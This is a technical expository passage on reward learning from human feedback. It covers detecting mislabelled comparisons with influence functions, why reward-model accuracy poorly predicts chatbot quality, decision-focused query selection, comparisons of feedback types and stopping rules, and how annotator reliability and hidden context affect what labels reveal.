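In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether influence can find bad labels. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful dataset and flipped 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. In a second dataset, they flipped 4.17% in favour of the more flattering response. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each dataset and ranked the labels by estimated harm. The validation set for the length test was 2,629 comparisons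 in which annotators had preferred the shorter response, and the set for the flattery test was 171 in which they had preferred the less flattering one.

A randomly chosen flipped label ranked as more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% of the time for flattery, compared with 50% for guessing. For length, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the flipped labels also caught about a third of the unflipped ones, so only about one in seven of the labels it caught had been flipped.

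Some of the others may have been real mistakes by the original annotators. When Min and colleagues applied the method to the dataset without flipping any labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. This is the best evidence in the study because these errors were not planted.

Compressing each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000 kept the computation manageable. Processing 100,000 labels then took about 11 hours. A validation set of 50 comparisons was enough to detect the planted biases, but it had to resemble the training data. With comparisons from a different dataset, the 80% figure fell to 62%.

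Correcting the labels had mixed results. When Min and colleagues reversed the most suspicious 9.84% of labels in the length experiment and retrained, accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on comparisons won by the shorter response but fell from 45% to 38% on those won by the longer one. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy went from 47% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. The correction mostly moved errors from one group to the other. In the flattery experiment, overall accuracy on 321 comparisons rose from 64% to 70%.

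Better labels may also improve the reward model only a little. In a simulation, Min and colleagues used 432 expert labels to work out how a less skilled annotator should weigh qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The annotator's agreement with the expert rose by 15.8 points, but the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2.

### Update strength

Update strength is the size of the parameter change that one piece of feedback causes. As the table of pushes showed, a label pushes the scores of the chosen and rejected responses apart with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the reward model computes each score by applying weights w to a fixed embedding, the gap between the two scores is w · d, where d is the difference between the embeddings. By the chain rule, a gradient step with learning rate η then changes the weights by η(1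 − p) d, which has length η(1 − p)‖d‖.

When the model rightly gives one response a probability of 0.95, a misclick has a factor of 0.95 and a correct label has a factor of 0.05, so the misclick looks 19 times as strong.

The model can learn nothing even when the total is large. Suppose it gives the favoured response a probability of 0.95 in 1,000 comparisons with the same d, and annotators choose that response 950 times. The 950 expected labels contribute 950 × 0.05 = 47.5 units of push in one direction, and the 50 surprising ones contribute 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 in the other. The updates total 95 units but cancel out, as they should, because the model's prediction was already correct.

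One baseline in Min and colleagues' experiment ranked labels by how little probability the trained reward model gave to the annotator's choice, which produces the same order as 1 − p. For length, this baseline ranked a flipped label above an unflipped one 62% of the time, while influence functions did so 80% of the time. Influence functions start from the same gradient but also compare its direction with trusted data, and in this experiment the direction mattered more than the size.

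In large networks, update strength is harder to interpret. Common optimisers such as AdamW rescale each step according to recent gradients, so the distance the parameters move is no longer proportional to 1 − p.

### High training loss and informativeness

A related claim is that data is informative if it is hard for the model to fit. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this claim about ActPRM, their method for training process reward models, which judge each step of a solution to a maths problem rather than the whole answer. ActPRM selects solutions where an ensemble's average prediction for some step is less than 95% confident or where the ensemble's members disagree. A larger language model, QwQ-32B, then labels them.

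ActPRM needed labels for half of a pool of 100,000 solutions to match the result of training on the whole pool, a label efficiency of 2. At that point it scored 3.3 points higher than random selection on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. But Duan and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the best by its ProcessBench score, so the test set was also used for tuning. Most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

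They then compared training on 256,000 selected solutions with training on 256,000 random ones from a pool of over a million. The model trained on the selected data did better on ProcessBench, although its training loss stayed about 0.05 higher. They take the higher loss as a sign that the data was "more challenging and informative".

The loss doesn't support the second half of that description. ActPRM selects solutions the model is unsure about, and uncertain predictions have a higher loss by definition. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average loss is 0.06 for predictions at 99% confidence and 0.20 at 95%. The gap would therefore appear even if the labels taught the model nothing.

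Wrong labels would also produce a gap in loss. If the model correctly predicts a label with 95% confidence, the loss is 0.05, and flipping the label raises it to 3.00. Flipping 1.7% of such labels would raise the average loss by 0.05, which is as large as the gap that Duan and colleagues observed. The ProcessBench result is better evidence of informativeness, because random errors would not improve it. To separate difficult solutions from mislabelled ones, Duan and colleagues could have had people check a sample of the solutions whose loss stayed high.

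### Accuracy, trained behaviour and new inputs

Developers want a chatbot that behaves well, and a reward model's accuracy on test comparisons is only a stand-in for that. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting chatbot.

One cause of this gap is that accuracy ignores the distance between scores. A reward model that gives three replies 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but it provides a much weaker training signal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the minimum training time increases as rewards vary less across the replies the chatbot is likely to write. The minimum scales as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times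 as long. They also proved, in a simplified setting, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant is not a reliable fix. The spread may come mainly from replies that the chatbot almost never writes, so the scores of likely replies stay close together after rescaling. The same reward model can also separate one chatbot's replies well and another's badly, so feedback that improves accuracy may help one chatbot and do little for another.

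Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that accuracy on their benchmark was a good guide to how well a reward model would pick the best of several replies, but a poorer guide to how well it would work in reinforcement learning. Training with the highest-scoring reward model did not guarantee a good chatbot, and results could get much worse when the reward model and the chatbot came from different model families.

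*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The models' accuracy on the HelpSteer3 dataset correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the chatbots trained with them. A score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.95. But the accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The low correlation shows that accuracy can't rank similar reward models, but it might have been higher across a wider range of accuracies.

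The choice of test comparisons also affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts chatbot quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, explained over 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* and *R-Align* also report that their own measures predict chatbot quality best, so it would be useful for other teams to repeat these comparisons.

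The value of extra labels also depends on how hard the developer optimises. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labels and K measures how far the chatbot moves from its starting point. More labels don't raise the limit if K is the smaller of the two. If log M is smaller, moving the chatbot further brings no more benefit and can do harm. When a reward model picks the best of N replies, K is roughly log N, so a developer with ten times as many labels can justify choosing from about ten times as many replies. A batch of feedback that seems worthless in a test with light optimisation can therefore still be useful under heavier optimisation.

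A chatbot that does well on familiar prompts may not do well on new ones. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of preparing preference data for Qwen3-8B, using an AI judge. Their own method had the higher win rate on prompts from the same source as the training data (67.3% against 64.9%) and on Arena-Hard, a separate set of prompts (68.6% against 61.3%). The other method had the higher win rate on AlpacaEval, another separate set (74.1% against 71.5%). Anyone who tested on only one set could have picked the wrong data for another.

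## Checking that the information matters for decisions

Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, and a developer gains nothing by telling them apart. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. Whether this does any harm depends on the task, so they compare sources of feedback and tasks by their invariances, the changes to a reward function that do not affect the data or the result.

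Feedback can also distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same decision. Suppose one candidate puts a short reply 1 point ahead of a long one, and another puts it 3 points ahead. Annotators would pick the short reply 73% of the time under the first candidate and 95% under the second, so a comparison has an expected information gain of 0.07 bits. After a few hundred answers the developer will know the size of the gap, but the chatbot will send the same short reply as before. The size matters only if the chatbot has to trade length against something else, such as accuracy.

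### More bits but no better decision

Suppose a bank is building a chatbot to answer customers' questions. The developer thinks there is an 80% chance that customers prefer short answers to long ones, and a 50% chance that they prefer rhyming poems to free verse. The two preferences are independent. Each answer of the wrong length loses 1 point, and the chatbot will never write a poem.

Regret is the value lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. If the developer chooses short answers now, the expected regret is 0.2 points. The table shows what one query would change, first with an annotator who always reports the true preference and then with one who does so 90% of the time.

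| Query | Gain, perfect annotator | Regret afterwards | Gain, 90% annotator | Regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme or free verse | 1.00 bits | 0.20 | 0.53 bits | 0.20 |
| Short or long answer | 0.72 bits | 0 | 0.36 bits | 0.10 |

The poem query gives more information about the reward function because the developer knows less about poems. But only the length query can improve the chatbot, and a perfect annotator's answer to it determines the decision.

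Information about the best action can be nearly worthless too. If the wrong length lost 0.01 points instead of 1, the length query would still reveal the best action but save only 0.002 points.

One remedy is to score each query by how much its answer would reduce expected regret, but this can undervalue answers that change the decision only when combined with others. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that customers prefer short answers, and the annotator is right 90% of the time. If the annotator picks the long answer, the probability that customers prefer short ones is still 68%, so one answer can't change the decision and the query scores zero. Two independent answers could change it, and asking twice would cut the expected regret from 0.05 to 0.019. The information gain from the first answer is positive (0.12 bits), so information gain is still a useful score, provided that the information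 is about something that affects the decision.

### Information about differences in return

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach and illustrates it with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes are unknown. The robot has time for four steps, and two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects an apple and the other collects corn. Choosing between the routes therefore takes only two queries, one about the apple and one about the corn, instead of the four needed to learn about every food.

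Their method, IDRL, compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. The return G(π) of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average, usually with less weight on later rewards. IDRL works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and train a policy for each. These are the plausibly best policies.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in return is the most uncertain:

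   π₁, π₂ = argmax H(G(π) − G(π′)).

3. Ask the query whose answer has the most mutual information with that difference:

   q = argmax I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q).

4. Update the reward model and go back to step 2, refreshing the policies from time to time.

With a Gaussian posterior, step 3 picks the query that leaves the least variance in the difference. Suppose the value of each food has a variance of 1, and the person's ratings contain noise with a variance of 1. A rating of any food gives 0.5 bits about the reward function. The difference between the routes is the value of the apple minus that of the corn, so its variance is 2. A rating of the apple lowers this to 1.5, which gives 0.21 bits about the difference, while a rating of the cherry gives no information about it.

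Lindner and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers. In two of the tasks, a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table gives the regret after 20 queries for two robot bodies, Swimmer and Ant.

| How the method chose queries | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, with 20 updates of the policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
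| IDRL, with 1 update of the policies | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing queries by information gain about the reward worked no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the queries over the whole corridor. IDRL's first queries were about the area near the start, and later ones shifted away from it as the robot learned to move. IDRL found much better policies, though its reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall.

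IDRL requires more computation than the other methods. It took about 40 hours on these tasks, while the others took two or three. Updating the policies only once cut IDRL's time to about 20 hours for Swimmer and 10 for Ant.

The advantage also varies by task. In a simple driving simulator, IDRL was only slightly better than ordinary information gain. A version for neural networks was given 1,400 comparisons on each of eight standard movement tasks. It learned faster on average, but it did worse than random selection on a few tasks and took about 80 hours instead of 20. Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL looks for a good policy in one environment, so its reward model may not generalise well to others. In the food example, the robot never learns whether the person likes pears, which will matter if someone later moves a wall.

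### Treating similar rewards as equivalent

Ellis and colleagues designed their method for reward models that developers train in one setting and use in another. The developer first chooses a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two reward functions w and w′ behave in the setting where they will be used. The best query is the one that, on average, leaves the remaining candidates most alike:

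score(Q) = Σ P(a) · average of f(w, w′), summed over the possible answers a.

Here w and w′ are two independent draws from the posterior after answer a. For the bank, f could be 0 if both reward functions favour the same length of answer and −1 if they don't. At the start, two draws disagree 32% of the time, so the average is −0.32. The poem query doesn't change this average. The length query raises it to 0 with a perfect annotator and to −0.15 with one who is right 90% of the time.

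As with expected information gain, Bayes' rule gives a form that needs samples only from the current posterior:

score(Q) = Σ { average of [P(a | w) · P(a | w′) · f(w, w′)] / average of P(a | w) }.

The method has to compare the samples in pairs, and 100 reward functions make 4,950 pairs.

Three choices of f did well in the experiments. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of queries, the second compares how they rank a set of trajectories (sequences of situations and actions), and the third is EPIC, a published distance between reward functions. In one test, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient, and a different make of arm then used the learned reward. In another, simulated users judged the writing in a Reddit forum about pets' health, and the researchers tested the learned reward on a philosophy forum. The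 method beat ordinary information gain in both tests, and the largest improvement across all the experiments was 85%.

These users answered according to a known reward function, and about 95% of their answers were correct. The reward for Reddit comments was a weighted sum of 11 measurements, such as reading ease and sentiment. Ellis and colleagues leave the extension to large neural networks for future work. Choosing f well is also hard. On the Reddit data, the version that matched predicted answers did better than the version that matched rankings, even when the test was about rankings. Ellis and colleagues suspect that choosing one query at a time caused this.

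### Reducing the worst-case error

IDRL and Ellis and colleagues' method both need a posterior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use only the feasible set, which contains every reward function consistent with the feedback. If L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when r is the true reward, then the smallest error that the developer can guarantee is

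worst-case error = min over x of [max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x)].

They define the information gain of new feedback as the reduction in this error. Since the developer doesn't know the answer in advance, the rule is to pick the query whose least helpful answer would reduce the error the most.

Measuring the error also shows when ambiguity is harmless. In one of their examples, a first reward function gives three actions 1, 0 and 0 points, and a second gives them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The two disagree about the best action, so a test that requires every candidate to recommend the same action would fail. But always taking the first action loses at most Δ. If Δ is 0.01, more feedback could hardly improve the result. (The paper suggests mixing the first two actions equally, but that would lose half a point under the first reward function.)

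The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. The data and computation it needs provably grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. In a small simulation with six pieces of feedback, the difference between two policies could be anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL chose the midpoint, 0.20, which guarantees an error of at most 0.82. Using an arbitrary reward function consistent with the feedback could have given an error of 1.64. The true difference was 0.39.

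This simulation illustrates the guarantee but doesn't test the rule for choosing queries. Rob-ReL also covers only some kinds of task, and the rule requires solving a worst-case problem for every possible answer. If the developer treats each answer as a strict constraint, one misclick can remove the true reward from the feasible set. Allowing for misclicks avoids this, but then a single answer rules nothing out, so the worst case never improves.

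### Feedback as a choice between trajectories

Comparing kinds of feedback is a good test of these ideas, because the kind that reveals most about the reward may not be the one that leads to the best behaviour. Such a comparison needs a common scale. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, provide one by treating each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where each option corresponds to a trajectory:

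| Feedback | Options | Corresponding trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Emergency stop | Press the button or do nothing | The path up to the stop, followed by standing still, or the full path |

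The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summed over all the options c′,

where r(c) is the reward of the corresponding trajectory and β is the rationality parameter, which describes how reliably the person's choices follow the reward. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If stopping is worth 3 points more than carrying on, the person presses the button with a probability of 95%. Doing nothing is a choice as well, so a person who watches without intervening gives some evidence that the robot's path is acceptable.

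A choice from N options can give at most log₂ N bits. The limit is 1 bit for a comparison or a stop, but almost 10 bits for a demonstration with 1,000 possible routes. Jeon and colleagues show the difference in a grid where a robot has to get past a rug. When both routes in a comparison reach the goal, the answer contains no information about how much the goal is worth. A demonstration does provide this information, because the person could have shown a route that doesn't reach the goal.

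The drawback is that the learner has to guess which options the person had. If a person can't physically guide a robot arm along the best route but the learner assumes they could, it will wrongly infer that they rejected that route.

### How the ranking depends on the measure

Larian, Belsare and colleagues, in *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, ranked these four kinds of feedback in several ways. They began with a grid of two rows and three columns, where the reward depends on two weights. If Φ is the total of each feature along a trajectory, every preference puts a constraint on the weights w:

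w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(other)) ≥ 0.

Reward ambiguity is the size of the region that satisfies all the constraints. Comparisons left the smallest region, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

A comparison can involve any two trajectories. The two trajectories in a correction must share a starting point, and a stop compares a trajectory only with a shortened version of itself. A demonstration ranks the best trajectory above the others but doesn't rank the others against each other. The complete set of comparisons therefore includes every constraint that the other kinds of feedback could add.

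That argument assumes that someone has made all the comparisons. Larian and colleagues simulated three million of them in the small grid, but used only 500 constraints for demonstrations, which came from comparing the best route from each of five cells with 100 random routes. The ranking shows how far each kind of feedback could eventually narrow down the reward, but not how useful a single answer is.

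They then simulated a learner with at most 15 demonstrations or 40 pieces of any other kind of feedback, and averaged the results over 20 runs. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is a random one. After about four demonstrations, regret was close to zero. Regret fell faster with corrections than with comparisons, where it levelled off above zero. With stops, it kept fluctuating.

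| Measure | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity with complete feedback | Comparisons | Corrections | Demonstrations | Stops |
| Certainty about the reward with limited feedback | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Stops |
| Regret with limited feedback | Demonstrations | Corrections | Comparisons | Stops |

Demonstrations move from third place to first because each one shows good behaviour directly and implies a preference over every alternative. Forty comparisons are far too few for a full ranking, since sorting just 100 trajectories can take at least 525 comparisons when nothing is known about how their rewards are related.

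With the same amount of feedback, comparisons made the learner more certain about the reward, but corrections gave it a better policy, so their order is reversed between the last two rows. Larian and colleagues suggest that corrections are especially useful when the task is to reach a goal. A correction improves on something the robot did, whereas many comparisons are between two trajectories that no good policy would follow.

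### Deciding when to stop

The same distinction affects when to stop collecting feedback. In the bank example, the developer starts with 1.72 bits of uncertainty. A perfect answer about poems leaves 0.72 bits, and one about length leaves 1 bit. A developer who stops when uncertainty falls below 0.8 bits would stop after the poem query, with a 20% chance of choosing the wrong length. After the length query they would keep collecting feedback, even though the remaining uncertainty is about poems and doesn't affect their decision.

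Larian and colleagues compared three stopping rules:

- **Regret:** stop when the posterior gives a probability of at least 95% that the current policy's regret is below a threshold. With 100 sampled reward functions, the policy must have low regret under at least 95 of them.
- **Entropy:** stop when posterior entropy has fallen by a chosen fraction of the range between its highest and lowest values in earlier calibration runs.
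- **Convergence:** stop when the policy has stayed the same for a chosen number of steps.

They scored each rule by F1, which combines how often it was right to stop with how many of the right moments it caught. A perfect score is 1. These are the averages over a range of thresholds in a 5 by 5 grid:

| Rule | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
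| Entropy | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Convergence | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The regret rule beat the entropy rule for every kind of feedback. It also led overall except on emergency stops, where it scored 0.05 and the convergence rule scored 0.07. That is hardly a success for the convergence rule, since a policy that isn't learning also stays the same. Larian and colleagues note that, on emergency stops, the convergence rule stopped with policies that still had high regret.

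No rule worked well except with demonstrations. A score of 0.20 for comparisons is too low to rely on, and most language reward models learn from comparisons. The averages also depend on the thresholds. The regret rule's thresholds ran from 0.1 to 1.5, so a third of them would accept a policy worse than random. The entropy rule's thresholds went up to 0.6, and the learner's average certainty never came close to that. A developer who tuned each threshold might see a smaller difference between the rules.

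### Six kinds of feedback in larger simulations

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The researchers simulated comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, ratings from 1 to 10, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description is a score for a whole group of similar situations and actions, and a descriptive preference is a judgement of which of two groups is better. Each reward model learned from 10,000 segments of behaviour or 10,000 such groups.

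Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best policies, though demonstrations did better on one swimming task. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons. Adding noise hurt descriptions less than most other kinds of feedback. Moderate noise sometimes improved policies trained on corrections, perhaps because it made the model rely less on pairs that hardly differed.

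Descriptions may not work as well when people provide them. The simulation calculated each description by averaging the true rewards in a group, and few people could accurately score thousands of groups of joint angles and motor commands. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect from people.

As with chatbots, a more accurate reward model didn't guarantee better behaviour. On a task with a simulated humanoid, some policies came close to expert performance even though the learned rewards correlated poorly with the true ones. With a four-legged robot, the correlation was high but the policies were mediocre. Across the environments, this correlation was only weakly related to how well the policies performed.

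Combining all six kinds of feedback didn't reliably help. Averaging the six reward models worked as well as the best single model on one running task, but no better than the average single model on a walking task.

### Counting the annotator's effort

All these rankings count pieces of feedback, which take different amounts of work. Larian and colleagues leave this question for future research, noting that a stop takes little effort and a demonstration takes a lot. A fairer measure is

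value per minute = expected reduction in regret / expected minutes of the annotator's time.

Suppose a demonstration takes two minutes and reduces expected regret by 0.30, while a comparison takes four seconds and reduces it by 0.02. The demonstration reduces regret 15 times as much per answer, but comparisons reduce it twice as fast, by 0.30 per minute instead of 0.15. Demonstrations can become the faster option as learning goes on, because later comparisons may reduce regret by less.

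At these speeds, the four demonstrations that brought regret close to zero in Larian and colleagues' experiment would take eight minutes, enough time for 120 comparisons. Their simulation ended at 40 comparisons, so it doesn't show which kind of feedback is better for the same effort. The time a stop takes is harder to estimate. Pressing the button takes a second, but someone has to watch the robot between stops. If they watch for ten minutes and press the button twice, each stop has taken five minutes.

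A robot could use such a measure to decide what kind of question to ask next. Jeon and colleagues propose their common scale partly for this purpose, because it lets a learner calculate the expected information gain of a demonstration and a comparison in the same units. INQUIRE, a 2023 system by Fitzgerald and colleagues, also addresses how a robot should choose which specific feedback to ask people for.

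The time per answer has to be estimated for the people who will do the work. Someone who has never steered a robot arm may need ten minutes for a demonstration instead of two, which would cut its value per minute to 0.03 in the example above. The demonstration may also be too clumsy to be close to the best trajectory, which would make the reduction in regret smaller.

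## When little is known about the annotator

Every calculation so far needs a rule linking the annotator's answer to the reward. A developer who knows little about the annotator has to guess that rule, and a wrong guess makes them miscalculate how many bits of information the answer provides.

Metz and colleagues remark that informativeness is hard to judge, which is true for annotators as well as developers. Annotators may unknowingly spend ten minutes on a comparison the model already predicts with 99% confidence, then rush the next one, which would have reduced the model's uncertainty. The developer can see that uncertainty but not the annotator's state of mind, which Metz and colleagues say includes knowledge and exhaustion.

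### What a label leaves out

A stored comparison may contain only a prompt, two responses and a choice. At least six things are then missing:

| Missing information | Example | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 200 labels come from one person | Treating one person's taste as a consensus |
| Reliability | An annotator often clicks without thinking | Counting noise as evidence |
| Expertise | A lawyer judges both legal and medical answers | Trusting both judgements equally |
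| Criteria | One person rewards politeness, another accuracy | Learning an average that suits neither |
| Attention | Someone is alert at nine and tired at five | Using one reliability figure for the whole day |
| Part judged | A viewer reacts only to the end of a clip | Crediting or blaming the whole clip |

A developer can know some things about an annotator, such as their name and qualifications, but not others, such as whether they read the second reply to the end.

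### What one label is worth

The rationality parameter β, which is 1 in the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, multiplies the reward gap:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · (r(A) − r(B))).

With β = 0 the annotator picks at random, and as β grows they choose the higher-reward response almost every time.

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. One puts reply A 2 points ahead of reply B, and the other puts it 2 points behind. The value of a single label depends on who gives it:

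| Who answers | Chance that the choice fits the true reward | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator with β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 bits |
| An annotator with β = 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.04 bits |
| Someone anonymous from a pool where half have β = 1 and half answer at random | 0.69 | 0.11 bits |
| Someone from the same pool, when the developer knows which kind they are | 0.88 or 0.50 | 0.24 bits on average |

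The last two rows describe the same people giving the same answers. If the developer knows which kind of annotator gave each answer, half the labels provide 0.47 bits each and the rest provide none, for an average of 0.24 bits per label. Without that knowledge, the developer has to discount every label, including the good ones, and loses more than half the information.

Partial attention has a similar effect. Metz and colleagues describe a person who rates a whole episode based on one striking part of it. Suppose replies A and B differ only in their last paragraph, which half the annotators never reach. Those who stop early see identical text, so they guess, and an anonymous label again provides 0.11 bits. If the openings differ as well, the labels become misleading, because the reward model may attribute a preference about the opening to the ending. Using shorter items reduces this risk,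 as does asking annotators to mark the passage that decided their choice.

### Why choices cannot separate the reward from the annotator

β cannot be estimated from the same labels as the reward, however many labels one annotator provides, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward difference. For example, a gap of 2 points judged with β = 0.25 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 0.5 points judged with β = 1.

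A reward model trained with the usual formula learns smaller gaps between scores when its annotators are noisy, so its scores already reflect their unreliability. For such a model, β = 1 means "about as reliable as the people who supplied the training labels". A developer who lowers β to allow for those people's mistakes corrects for those mistakes twice.

The developer also can't be sure whether an annotator likes or dislikes what they pick without assuming something about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and contains all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. An annotator who always picks the longer reply may like long replies,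 may dislike them and reliably choose what they dislike, or may have no preference and click out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity doesn't help the learner choose the first explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the description, so the opposite reward is about as simple as the sensible one. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person has no preferences at all, are among the simplest. They conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation.

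In practice, developers assume that people choose what they prefer more often than not. This rules out the reversed reward but leaves subtler questions open, such as whether annotators pick long replies because they are more useful or because they look more expert. If both explanations predict the same choices, observing those choices has zero expected information gain about which explanation is right.

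### Assuming the wrong reliability

A developer who can't estimate β often sets it to 1. Suppose ten annotators with β = 0.25 compare replies A and B from the example above. Each label should multiply the odds in favour of the reward function it supports by 1.65, but a developer who assumes β = 1 multiplies them by 7.4. After a six-to-four vote, the developer is 98% sure that the majority's reward function is correct, but should be only 73% sure. They report an entropy drop of 0.87 bits instead of 0.16. The majority of ten such annotators backs the wrong reward function 13% of the time, and the developer is then at least 98% sure that the wrong function is correct.

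Underestimating β does less damage than overestimating it. If the annotators have β = 1 and the developer assumes 0.25, a typical nine-to-one vote still leads to 98% confidence in the right reward function.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found the same asymmetry in simulated grid worlds, where overestimating β led to much worse behaviour than underestimating it. They also proved that when a person makes a mistake, the learner's probability for that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains a best fit whatever β the learner assumes. They advise erring towards a low β.

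The researchers also tested a way to measure β. Each simulated person first gave five answers about each of four reward functions that the learner already knew. The learner chose the β that best fitted these answers, then used it to learn an unknown reward. This worked almost as well as knowing the true β. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by adding slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner also chose which kind of feedback to request.

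Fitting β helps with only some systematic biases. It helped when simulated people were short-sighted, but not when they were too optimistic about where their actions would lead. For the optimists, the best-fitting β varied from one reward function to another, so a value measured on a known reward didn't carry over to an unknown one.

The right β also affects which kind of feedback to collect. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations gave the most information when people were highly rational, but comparisons gave more when people were less rational. Someone who chooses almost at random among all possible routes will probably demonstrate an uninformative one, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two useful options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that rationality may change with fatigue, so the best kind of feedback could change during a session.

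### Labels that mix different criteria

When we use a single β, we assume that everyone has the same reward and differs only in how reliably they follow it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when this is false. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering or which instructions they received.

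Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. The developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 point from reading about it, while the other 20% gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points. But if everyone picks what suits them, 80% of the labels will favour leaving the information out, and the reward model will learn to score responses higher without it. After 1,000 labels, the model will have very little uncertainty about this ranking.

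More labels can't correct the error. If the low-income students gained only 2 points, no label would change, but the average user would lose 0.4 points and leaving the information out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always show which option has the higher average value.

If every pair of responses is equally likely to appear, the reward model provably ranks them by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that a response wins against all the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank a brief reply first, a balanced one second and a rambling one third, while 40% rank them balanced, rambling, brief. The brief reply beats the balanced one 60% of the time. But the balanced reply wins 70% of its comparisons overall and the brief one only 60%, so the reward model puts the balanced reply first. Without the rambling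 reply, the brief one would have won. The majority could also make the brief reply win by dishonestly ranking the balanced one last.

When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, the learned ranking usually matches the ranking by average value. Hidden context is harmful when it affects some responses much more than others, as it does with the grant.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a check that works without annotator records. Instead of one score per response, their model learns a distribution of scores, and r² is the share of the total variation that the responses themselves explain. A low r² suggests that something else influenced the labels. They tried this on Anthropic's dataset, in which annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness:

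| Training labels | r², bell-shaped distributions | r², distributions over fixed score levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture. But a value of 0.53 indicates mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other, so no single threshold works for every version. The check is useful for comparing parts of a dataset using the same version of the model. It can't show whether a low value comes from conflicting criteria or careless answers.

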